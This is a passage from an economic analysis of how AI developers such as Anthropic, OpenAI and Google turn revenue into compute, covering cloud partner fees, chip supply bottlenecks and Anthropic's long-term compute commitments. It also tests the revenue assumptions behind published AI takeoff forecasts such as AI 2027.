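The reported terms may explain the increase. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners about half of its gross margin on the sales they host. Half the margin on a dollar of sales is 15 cents when those sales cost 70 cents to serve, and 35 cents when the cost falls to 30 cents. These amounts are close to the fees in the accounts, although half of Anthropic's overall margin of 85 percent would be higher, at about 42 cents.

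If those terms are right, Anthropic keeps only half of any efficiency gain on almost half of its sales. When an engineer cuts the cost of serving each dollar of sales made through the cloud by 20 cents, Anthropic and a rival such as Amazon each earn 10 cents more.

OpenAI had a different arrangement with Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's models on its own servers, paid for the compute and gave OpenAI 20 percent of the revenue. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of these sales. With a serving cost of 15 cents and a fee of 35 cents, Anthropic keeps 50 cents of each dollar of cloud sales, compared with 20 cents for OpenAI under the old deal and nothing under the new one. The revenue share was one term in a larger agreement, so OpenAI may have gained something elsewhere. But losing it gives OpenAI a strong reason to persuade Microsoft's customers to buy from OpenAI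 directly.

Cloud platforms can charge this much because they already have the customers. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece concluded that when rivals can imitate an invention, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it. He gave the example of the British company EMI, which brought the CT scanner to market in the early 1970s but had little experience of selling to hospitals or training their staff. Competitors such as General Electric had that experience, and EMI lost the lead within a few years.

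Anthropic is in a better position than EMI because it also sells directly and customers ask for Claude by name. But its partners have other kinds of leverage. They supply its compute, and at the end of 2025 they were responsible for collecting 60 percent of its unpaid customer bills, according to Business Standard. Anthropic warns investors that these partners can see its prices and commercial terms and could favor their own models.

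### Cursor and its suppliers

An application firm that can switch models should be able to get better terms by making developers compete for its business. Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, looked like a good example. A programmer could switch from Claude to a GPT model in a menu.

Cursor's suppliers still had a lot of power over it. The best coding models came from very few companies, and those companies also sold their own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If Cursor and a model developer both sell a programmer the same $60 of model use, the developer can charge $60 plus the cost of running its own product, while Cursor has to add its costs to a price that already includes the developer's profit.

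Cursor's subscriptions made this worse, since heavy users cost more to serve but paid the same price. In June 2025 the company changed its $20 plan from a fixed number of requests to $20 of model use at the developers' list prices. Users complained about unexpected charges, and in July the company apologized and offered refunds. That October it released Composer, its own coding model. An application firm with a passable model can use it for easy work and pay for outside models only for hard work, which protects the firm's margin and reduces the developer's sales.

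SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, then bought Cursor. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed doing so on November 12. Anthropic had similarly cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

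Both decisions turned away paying customers, whose revenue could have helped buy chips. But selling a model inside a rival's product helps that rival keep its users and lets it learn from how programmers respond to the model's answers. OpenAI may also lose less than it appears to, because if a programmer leaves Cursor for Codex, OpenAI gets the whole $100 instead of $60.

Cursor can still buy from developers willing to sell to it, but with fewer sellers it is less likely to get a good price. Anthropic would have an extra reason to hesitate before cutting Cursor off, because it rents a large amount of compute from SpaceX. Either side could originally cancel that contract with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A developer's treatment of a customer can depend on who owns the customer's parent company and what else that company supplies.

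### Google's shorter chain

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, owns the data centers that house them, and trains Gemini, which it sells through its own cloud. It still pays TSMC, memory chip makers, and Broadcom, which helps with the TPUs. But Google keeps much of the profit that, in Anthropic's case, goes to other companies.

In the example, Anthropic pays $33 for compute. Suppose Google avoids the data-center owner's $4.60 and half of Nvidia's $12.40, and the other half goes to Broadcom and Google's own chip designers. If Google's chips do as much work as Nvidia's, the same compute costs Google about $22.

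This matters for growth because the price of compute is in the denominator of the growth factor, g = k·u·r/p. A developer that doubles its compute every year at rental prices would almost triple it at two thirds of the price. That is as fast as the leader in the earlier example, whose better model earned 50 percent more from each serving unit. Google could therefore sell a clearly worse model and still match the growth of a leader that rents. Its advantage is larger still because it pays no outside fee when customers buy Gemini through its cloud.

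The advantage is smaller if Google could have rented the same chips to someone else. A machine that costs Google $22 to run and would bring in $33 from Anthropic effectively costs $33 when Google uses it for Gemini, because Google gives up the rent. Chips rented to Anthropic are also unavailable to Gemini, and Epoch AI's count of compute excludes them from the total for Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. Google as a whole earns the $11 margin either way and can spend it on more machines. Gemini benefits only if Google's managers give it those machines, and they also have a search business, outside tenants and shareholders to satisfy.

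When Anthropic sells more work, Google profits too, even though the two are direct rivals. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to Rijo. If a third of that were margin, as in the example, Google would have about $40 billion that it could spend on its own data centers.

Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to reduce the number of companies that take a margin on their computing. Anthropic has agreed to $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was designing a chip with Broadcom. A developer that leases chips and puts them in its own building may avoid some of the cloud provider's margin, but it also bears more of the loss if the chips sit idle. The saving depends on large, steady sales, so an established leader can attempt this more easily than a small follower, though not more easily than Google.

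### When suppliers are also shareholders

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and the two have conditionally promised up to $35 billion more, Hindustan Times reports. Like them, Microsoft both invests in an AI developer and is paid by it. Microsoft was one of OpenAI's main investors in 2025 and received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and roughly half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to leaked accounts summarized by Cape Fear Advisors.

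Such arrangements can make demand for AI look higher than it is. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it all on renting the cloud company's chips, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue even if nobody has bought any AI labor. But Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon, six times what Amazon has invested in it so far, so most of that money has to come from customers or other backers.

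Microsoft's support for OpenAI is also hard to measure from its investment alone. A May 2026 briefing that appears with The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* puts Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI at more than $100 billion. Only $13 billion of that was investment, and the rest included the cost of building and running data centers.

Investors can also be customers. About 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 came from Microsoft and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. They may have bought the service because it was useful, or partly because OpenAI's growth raised the value of their shares. The accounts don't show why they bought it, so this revenue is weaker evidence of demand than the same amount from a bank or hospital with no stake in OpenAI.

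Anthropic's cloud sales are different because the customer supplies the money, as when an insurer buys Claude through Amazon. In June 2026, before Anthropic's accounts were public, PitchBook suggested that revenue from Amazon and Google might be 15 to 30 percent of the total and subtracted it to find Anthropic's "real" revenue, which wrongly excluded what these customers spent. PitchBook more reasonably warned that a customer could keep spending the same amount while Anthropic received less of it. Of every $100 a customer spent through a cloud platform, Anthropic would have received about $84 in 2025 and $65 in early 2026.

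A cloud company that owns part of a developer might also charge it less for compute if the deal raises the value of its stake. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly on its Anthropic stock. A gain of that size could justify a discount on chips, although the contracts don't show whether Amazon gave one. A discount would make the developer's margin look better than that of a rival paying full rent, even if both used their chips equally well.

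Some of the cost of these deals may not appear in Anthropic's operating results. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports $10.4 billion of other expenses in the first nine months of 2026, mainly from recording the assets and liabilities in its financing agreements with partners. That is more than half of Anthropic's compute spending in the same period. If a quarter of it was part of the price of getting chips, Anthropic's compute bill would be about 14 percent higher, and its revenue per dollar of compute over those nine months would fall from $1.77 to about $1.55.

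## Turning revenue into compute when chips are scarce

After paying its partners and staff, a developer can spend the rest of its revenue on compute. But most of the chips that will be in use over the next few months are already in data centers or on order, so for a while, extra spending mainly changes who gets them and how much they cost.

### From an order to a running chip

TSMC builds an AI chip's circuits on a disc of silicon over several months. In a step called advanced packaging, a factory joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Another company builds these packages into servers, which need a building with cooling and a large supply of electricity.

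The waits in the table are rough industry figures, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Orders placed since then have probably lengthened some of them.

| Link | Rough wait | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | Three to five months for a chip; two to three years for a new factory | TSMC makes most advanced chips and at times can't meet demand |
| Advanced packaging | Weeks for a chip; a year or more for a new production line | Specialized machines and factory space, much of it also TSMC's |
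| High-bandwidth memory | Several months for a memory stack; two years or more for a new factory | Only three large makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Power equipment | Two to three years for a large transformer; three to five for a large gas turbine | Few manufacturers, with long order books |
| Grid connection | Two to seven years | Utilities have to study each request and build lines and substations |
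| Building | One to two years | Construction crews, permits and electrical equipment |
| Installation | A few weeks to three months | Cabling, cooling and testing |

A buyer can wait for several of these inputs at once, so the slowest one determines when the compute is ready. A shortage of one input also leaves the others idle. In late 2025, Satya Nadella said Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

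Money can shorten some of the waits. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened the first part of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, by moving into an empty factory and generating electricity on site with gas turbines. Anthropic may be trying something similar. According to Observer, the Financial Times reported a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, but Reuters couldn't verify the report.

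Chip fabrication is much harder to speed up. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips is in Taiwan and that efforts to build enough elsewhere are at an early stage, according to Financial Express (2026). A developer that offered TSMC twice the price might move up the queue, but TSMC couldn't open another factory for years.

Recent contracts suggest a total wait of about a year to a year and a half. In July 2026 Anthropic leased a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky that the owner will deliver between late 2027 and early 2028. Its contract with Microsoft dates from November 2025, and the minimum payments began a year later. Suppliers can also miss their dates. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that some of the chip capacity Microsoft rents from other companies is arriving later than planned.

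### What a higher bid buys

Suppose the supply of compute is fixed for a year at *S* units and every buyer pays the same rent. The rent settles where buyers' total spending just pays for the supply:

rent = total spending / S

A developer that spends *b* therefore gets

compute = b / rent = S × (b / total spending)

Its share of compute equals its share of spending. A higher bid raises the rent, but it doesn't create any chips.

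For example, suppose 10 million H100-equivalents are available. The leader spends $80 billion a year and everyone else spends $120 billion, so the rent is $20,000 a year and the leader gets 4 million. If the leader doubles its budget to $160 billion, total spending rises to $280 billion and the rent rises to $28,000. The leader now gets 5.7 million, which is 43 percent more compute for twice the money. The additional 1.7 million effectively cost about $47,000 each, because the leader also has to pay the higher rent on its first 4 million.

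In general, a developer with a share *s* of spending that multiplies its budget by *m*, while others spend what they did before, multiplies its compute by

m / (1 + s·(m − 1))

Doubling its budget gives a developer 82 percent more compute if it starts with a tenth of the market, 43 percent more if it starts with two fifths, and 25 percent more if it starts with three fifths. The gain shrinks because the larger a developer's share, the more its own bidding raises the rent it pays. This corrects the earlier growth model, which held the rent fixed.

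Scarcity doesn't protect the follower, however. If one of the other buyers is a follower that spends $40 billion, it starts with 2 million H100-equivalents, half as many as the leader. After the leader doubles its budget, the follower's $40 billion buys only 1.4 million, a quarter of the leader's total. The ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's has doubled, as it would have with unlimited chips, but part of the increase came from the follower getting fewer chips. That could matter in a takeoff, since a leader might care more about staying ahead than about moving fast.

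The follower can restore the original compute ratio by doubling its budget. If every buyer does the same, the rent doubles and they all end up with the compute they started with. Both developers could then reinvest their revenue as fast as they earn it and only make chip owners richer.

The example assumes that other buyers keep their budgets fixed and accept fewer chips. If they refused to give up any, the leader's extra money would only raise the rent. If they had little use for the chips and left when the rent rose slightly, the leader could get close to double its chips.

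Chip supply is fixed only for a period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. A leader with two or three years to spend its money, unlike one in a six-month takeoff, can buy a large part of such an increase without taking chips from anyone else.

### Who has the world's compute

How much a leader's bidding would raise the rent depends on its share of the market, and frontier developers' shares are still fairly small. By Epoch AI's count, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were operating if chips took one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they took two.

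Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute at that date, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Anthropic had perhaps 1.1 to 1.3 million, and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, had 0.6 to 0.7 million. Together the three had about 20 to 30 percent of the world's operating AI compute. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how long installation takes.

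Google owned about a quarter of all the AI compute sold, and Meta about a tenth. But both also use chips to choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents out many of its chips. Epoch AI guesses that their frontier AI divisions used about half of what the parent companies owned, or about 15 percent of the world total. If so, Google DeepMind may not have had more compute than OpenAI, although Google as a whole had far more.

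At OpenAI's share of 10 to 15 percent, the formula suggests that doubling the budget would buy around 75 to 80 percent more compute. A leader today could therefore turn most of its extra revenue into chips if it could bid for all the compute in the world, but most owners are using their chips or have promised them to someone else.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Epoch AI counts Colossus 1 as roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Based on figures for the end of 2025, that alone would raise Anthropic's compute from a little under twice xAI's to more than four times xAI's. This is the clearest case so far of a developer using money to take compute from a rival. But the first version of the contract paid SpaceX up to $15 billion a year, and Epoch AI suspects that this included a large premium. SpaceX was also aiming to expand Colossus 2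 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so some of Anthropic's money may be helping a rival buy newer chips.

### Why chips don't all go to the highest bidder

In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute, 42 percent of what OpenAI spent. If both companies had paid the same prices, Anthropic would have had about 42 percent as much compute, but OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's data-center power at the end of the year. Epoch AI offers several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which may be cheaper than Nvidia's. Some of the gap may also come from accounting, or from OpenAI misjudging Anthropic's capacity. The comparison still suggests that a developer's budget is only a rough guide to its compute.

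Long contracts are one reason that extra spending brings a less than proportional increase in compute. A follower that has signed for seven years keeps its chips at the agreed price even if the leader offers the owner twice as much. The leader can bid only for new capacity and for machines whose contracts are ending. Suppose it has 1.6 million H100-equivalents on long contracts and rents another 500,000 from a pool of 2 million that are open to bidding. If it doubles its spending in that pool while other buyers spend the same as before, it gets 800,000. Its total compute rises from 2.1 million to 2.4 million, or 14 percent.

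A small pool of compute can also become expensive quickly. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, probably because of purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic paid a 50 percent premium on its $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, it spent about $1.7 billion of that because it hadn't ordered earlier.

Suppliers also choose their customers. When its H100s were scarce in 2023, Nvidia reportedly gave a large early supply to CoreWeave, a young cloud company it had invested in. Anthropic has warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A cloud company that believed a takeoff had begun might refuse to rent out chips at any price, because its own AI division would have a better use for them.

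Owning shares in a developer may, however, give suppliers a reason to favor it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as buyers of $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Together, these companies cover much of the supply chain from chip factory to data center. Each gains a little if Anthropic gets its chips on time, but a $26 billion stake split six ways is unlikely to outweigh a supplier's larger interests.

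A buyer can also get chips sooner by taking on some of the supplier's risk. Chip designers and cloud companies often pay in advance or promise to buy a minimum amount, because TSMC and the memory makers don't want to build factories for orders that might disappear. So a developer with good credit can reserve capacity before a richer but less predictable rival places an order.

Some suppliers even help finance the buyer's chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a Fortune report, describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company. The company will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom makes up the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the amount still owed. If $60 billion were owed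 and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. The analyst Gil Luria thinks Broadcom has to make such offers to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large customers.

This kind of credit ties the developer to the supplier's chips. Anthropic can use up to $42 billion of Broadcom's money, but only for eligible lease payments, and Google and AMD attach similar conditions to part of their funding. Revenue from customers doesn't carry these conditions, so a developer can spend it on whichever chips are cheapest.

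A developer that can run its models on several kinds of chip can look for capacity in more places. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says Google's TPUs would be harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies use them. This is a risk for lenders, but it means Anthropic faces fewer competing bidders for TPUs. Designing a chip only partly avoids the shortage, because Google's and Amazon's chips need the same factories, memory and electricity as Nvidia's.

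Governments also decide who can buy advanced chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. A Chinese developer with plenty of revenue may still have to use weaker domestic chips, rent computing power abroad or smuggle in restricted chips. The controls leave more of the best chips for American developers, presumably at a lower price, but they don't give one American developer an advantage over another.

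### Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments

Anthropic has dealt with these delays by committing to buy compute years in advance. Its filing of November 10, 2026, lists $900.9 billion in commitments, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The amount due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, was $70.7 billion. The version filed eight days earlier listed $69.8 billion for the same twelve months and $895.4 billion in total.

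The table shows the largest agreements Anthropic has named. The figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from Sean, and the others from Tom's Hardware. The amounts don't add up to the filing's total because some are minimums, some are ceilings and one is an estimate.

| Supplier | Amount, in billions of dollars | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About 161.2 | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | Only after a default |
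| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
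| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | In a few cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | Into 2034 | In some cases, including if Lambda can't lease the building in time |
| AMD | More than 20 expected | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaks the contract |

Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. If it uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it has to pay the difference. It also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, an amount not included in its table of obligations.

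The SpaceX contract has changed the most. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. After several amendments, the fee will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expects that to happen in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). The full fee comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's entire $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter.

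Anthropic got this capacity quickly because the machines were already running, but it may not keep it for long. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that either side can first give notice in January 2027 on one agreement and in March on the other. Both could be over by the end of May. Musk wrote that SpaceX asked for the short term. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so part of Anthropic's lead depends on chips that a rival can take back at about the time a fast takeoff would make them most valuable.

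### Fixed costs and customers who can leave

Most of these payments are fixed for years, but many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, about $1 for every $83 it has promised to others.

The next year looks manageable. Sean counts $146.7 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, about twice what falls due in the following twelve months. That total excludes the money from the share offering.

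After the first year, the bills rise to about $117 billion a year, because subtracting that year's $70.7 billion from the $451.6 billion leaves $380.9 billion for the three and a quarter years to the end of 2030. If compute took 58 percent of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to pay these bills, two and a half times its October run rate. Revenue had grown more than tenfold a year for two years, but the prospectus warns that it may not keep growing at all.

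Suppose instead that a price war or a better rival halves Anthropic's revenue from October's pace, to about $40 billion a year. Even if every dollar went to its commitments, Anthropic would be $30 billion short in the first year and about $77 billion short each year after that. The $146.7 billion would run out in the spring of 2029, and the share offering would pay for at least another year. This estimate is rough because the payments won't be evenly spread and Anthropic could leave some of its contracts. It also leaves out staff and partner fees, which would make the money run out sooner.

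A fall in revenue could also raise the cost of the credit meant to cover the shortfall. UA.News reports that Anthropic would normally pay 9 percent interest on the notes it can issue to Broadcom, but 13 percent if it failed to meet certain revenue conditions. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price.

To limit this risk, Anthropic plans around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Amodei explained this at a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If the forecasts are sound, revenue will exceed that level about nine times in ten, and the company will often have ordered less compute than it could sell. It then has to turn to the short-term market, as it did in the third quarter of 2026.

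If a leader went bankrupt anyway, the chips it used would still exist. Their owners would need new customers quickly, and a follower with cash could rent the chips at a discount.

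## Revenue assumptions in published takeoff scenarios

In the best-known takeoff scenarios, the leading developer's revenue multiplies every year, it always gets more chips, and it never comes close to bankruptcy. Such a scenario can rest on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that revenue from AI will grow extremely fast, and the second is that one developer will collect most of it. Revenue has grown about as fast as the scenarios assumed, but no developer has held a large share of it for long.

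### Aschenbrenner's $100 billion

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated when a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft would reach an annual AI revenue run rate of $100 billion. OpenAI's run rate had recently doubled in six months, from $1 billion to $2 billion. In what he called a very naive extrapolation, he assumed that a company would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and keep doubling every six months, reaching $100 billion in mid-2026. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months, so his assumptions actually point to autumn 2026.

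To show that the figure wasn't outlandish, he noted that Microsoft Office has about 350 million paying subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would take in $140 billion a year. The example leaves out competition. If a rival sold an equally good add-on for $20 a month, the same subscribers would bring in $28 billion.

Aschenbrenner expected revenue on this scale to help justify about $1 trillion a year of AI investment across the industry by 2027. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that the essay relied heavily on speculation, but its investment forecast has been fairly accurate. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

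His revenue date was about six months early, which is a small error for a forecast made two years ahead from so little data. Anthropic had a run rate of about $65 billion at the end of July 2026, and Reuters' sources expected it to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. But Anthropic isn't the kind of company he asked about, and the AI revenue of Google or Microsoft is hard to interpret because much of it is rent from developers. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View, which counts each payment only once and puts generative AI's revenue at $175 billion a year. By that count, the industry as a whole has passed $100 billion.

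Nothing in this forecast requires one winner, since several companies could each sell $100 billion of AI.

### OpenBrain's revenue

*AI 2027* is much more specific about revenue. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, which he co-wrote, projects the revenue and compute costs of its fictional leader, OpenBrain. Dean started from OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 revenue and let growth slow gradually to a little more than threefold a year. The figures are in billions of dollars.

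| Year | Revenue | Compute cost | Compute cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1.8 | 180% |
| 2024 | 4 | 6 | 150% |
| 2025 | 14 | 16 | 114% |
| 2026 | 45 | 40 | 89% |
| 2027 | 140 | 100 | 71% |

OpenBrain couldn't grow like this on its own revenue. A developer without outside money could spend at most the previous year's revenue on compute, but OpenBrain spends at least 2.2 times that each year. Its revenue doesn't cover even the same year's compute costs until 2026. Over the four years to 2026, revenue and compute costs each total about $64 billion, which leaves nothing for salaries. Investors have to make up the difference, as they do for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenBrain doesn't have a large surplus until 2027, when its revenue exceeds its compute costs by $40 billion.

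Dean expects the growth to come from agents, including "drop in remote workers". Yet the share of OpenBrain's compute that serves customers falls from a third in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026 and 13 percent by the end of 2027. The company delays releasing its best models in 2027 because they are so useful for its own research.

The scenario's revenue depends heavily on price. Its weakest assumption about revenue is probably that revenue per chip nearly doubles in a year while OpenBrain's rivals are only three to nine months behind. On Dean's figures, each H100-equivalent that serves customers brings in about $40,000 in 2026 and about $78,000 in 2027. More efficient models could do more work per chip, and Dean suggests that companies might pay a lot for early access to sensitive capabilities. But if OpenBrain held a model back for six months, some rivals could be selling a better one.

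### FutureSearch's two forecasts

FutureSearch worked out how OpenBrain might reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027. It first looked at how long large companies had taken to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion. Microsoft took 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, six. Four years would be a record but would fit the trend. The trend is weak evidence because the list includes only companies that reached $100 billion.

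FutureSearch listed the agents that customers might buy, from customer service workers to researchers, and multiplied plausible prices by plausible numbers of subscribers. According to *Comments on “AI 2027”*, a reader's critique, agents account for 60 percent of the revenue in this breakdown.

In May 2025, FutureSearch published its own forecast of OpenAI's revenue. Its median for mid-2027 was $39 billion a year, with an 80 percent interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. The $100 billion that *AI 2027* relied on was well above FutureSearch's 90th percentile.

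Agents account for $56 billion of the $61 billion gap between the $100 billion path and the median forecast. They bring in 60 percent of revenue, or $60 billion, on the $100 billion path, but only $3.7 billion in the median forecast. The rest of the median forecast was already ambitious, with 62 million consumer subscribers and $9 billion a year from ChatGPT's business subscriptions. So the $100 billion path mostly describes what OpenBrain would earn if AI could replace employees by 2027 and firms hired it quickly.

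### Where OpenBrain's chips come from

Dean projects that the leader's compute will grow 40-fold by December 2027, or about 3.4-fold a year. Growth in the world's stock of AI compute accounts for a factor of about 10. He expects the stock to reach 100 million H100-equivalents, growing 2.25-fold a year as chip efficiency rises 1.35-fold and chip production 1.65-fold. He thinks advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory will limit production.

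The other factor of four comes from the leader's share of the chip stock, which rises from 5 to 20 percent. Dean uses OpenAI as the example of a leader, and his projections for the other users show whose shares fall.

| User of compute | Share at the end of 2024 | Share at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as the leader | 5% | 20% |
| Google's frontier AI work | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
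| Meta's frontier AI work | 4% | 6% |
| Other American users | 23% | 11% |
| Users in the rest of the world, outside China | 18% | 11% |

The leader gains mostly at the expense of ordinary companies and of Google's and Meta's other businesses, while its closest rivals also grow quickly. It goes from having slightly less compute than Google's frontier AI work to having 1.25 times as much, but its lead over xAI shrinks from 2.5 times as much compute to 1.7 times. So even in a scenario known for its fast takeoff, revenue lets the frontier developers as a group outbid everyone else but doesn't let one of them outbuy the others.

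A fourfold increase in share is also hard to repeat, because another would give the leader 80 percent of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, together still use less than half of it. It expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once their share is much larger. Dean thinks that after 2027 a shortage of factory capacity could slow the growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. With the same gains in efficiency, the world's compute would then grow roughly 1.7-fold a year, and so would the compute of a leader whose share had stopped rising.

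OpenBrain also has to rent most of its compute. Dean assumes it spends about $90 billion on its own data centers, which hold 6 percent of the world's AI compute, and rents another 14 percent from companies such as Microsoft. In the scenario's "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain pulls far ahead of its American rivals because the president forces them to sell it most of their compute, not because of money. The sale raises its share from 20 to 50 percent.

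### The dispute over $140 billion

One reader objected to the claim that AI companies triple their revenue every year, because it seemed to rest only on OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024. Romeo Dean conceded that the record covered only about two years, though it had more than one data point a year. He argued that the forecast didn't depend on the trend. If AI became as capable as the scenario assumed, he found it easy to imagine a subscription business on the scale of Microsoft's office software division, which was in the $100 billion range. The reader was right that the evidence was thin, but tripling turned out to be too low an estimate. By You and Bye's figures, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

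*Comments on “AI 2027”* calls $140 billion in revenue in 2027 implausible. OpenAI didn't expect its revenue to pass $125 billion until 2029. The paper also argues that FutureSearch implicitly gave OpenAI a near-monopoly on agents, although OpenAI had no large technical advantage and businesses don't choose suppliers the way consumers do.

Dean replied that the scenario showed the most likely single path, which was faster than the authors' median, and agreed that $140 billion would be a poor median forecast. He thought the figure might even be conservative given the AI capabilities in the scenario. He also said that OpenBrain stood for whichever developer was ahead, so its revenue was roughly the maximum across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and others. He didn't think OpenBrain needed a monopoly to earn that much, because its lead would plausibly win it a large market share.

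The critic was right about agents, since Anthropic sold more of them than OpenAI in early 2026. Dean's definition protects his forecast from that mistake, but it also makes the forecast less useful as evidence for a revenue loop. OpenAI had the highest revenue in the industry in 2025, at $13 billion, and Anthropic will probably have the highest in 2026, at about $50 billion. Those figures are close to OpenBrain's path, but they come from two different companies, and revenue can compound into a lead in compute only if the same company stays in front.

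Dean notes that the developer best at automating AI research might not be the one with the most revenue. In a footnote to the compute forecast, he explains that he assumed a single leader because he expected a lead to compound through both revenue and automated research. He calls this a relatively uncertain point and says the numbers could describe any of the top one to three companies.

The critique's other main argument was that the money would run out. It projected that one company's research spending would reach $183 billion in 2028, more than the $155 billion that venture capitalists worldwide put into enterprise software in 2024. It argued that OpenAI couldn't raise that much without profits, and that Google would probably win if no takeoff had happened by 2029. So far, investors have been more willing to fund unprofitable companies than the critique expected. Anthropic raised about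 $93.5 billion in its share offering shortly after reporting an operating loss. But the hardest years in the projection are still to come, and Google can still pay for chips with its other profits.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

Some of the same authors now use revenue differently. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) adds revenue to the forecasting model of their organization, the AI Futures Project. The model predicts when a developer will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

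They first relate the leading developer's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

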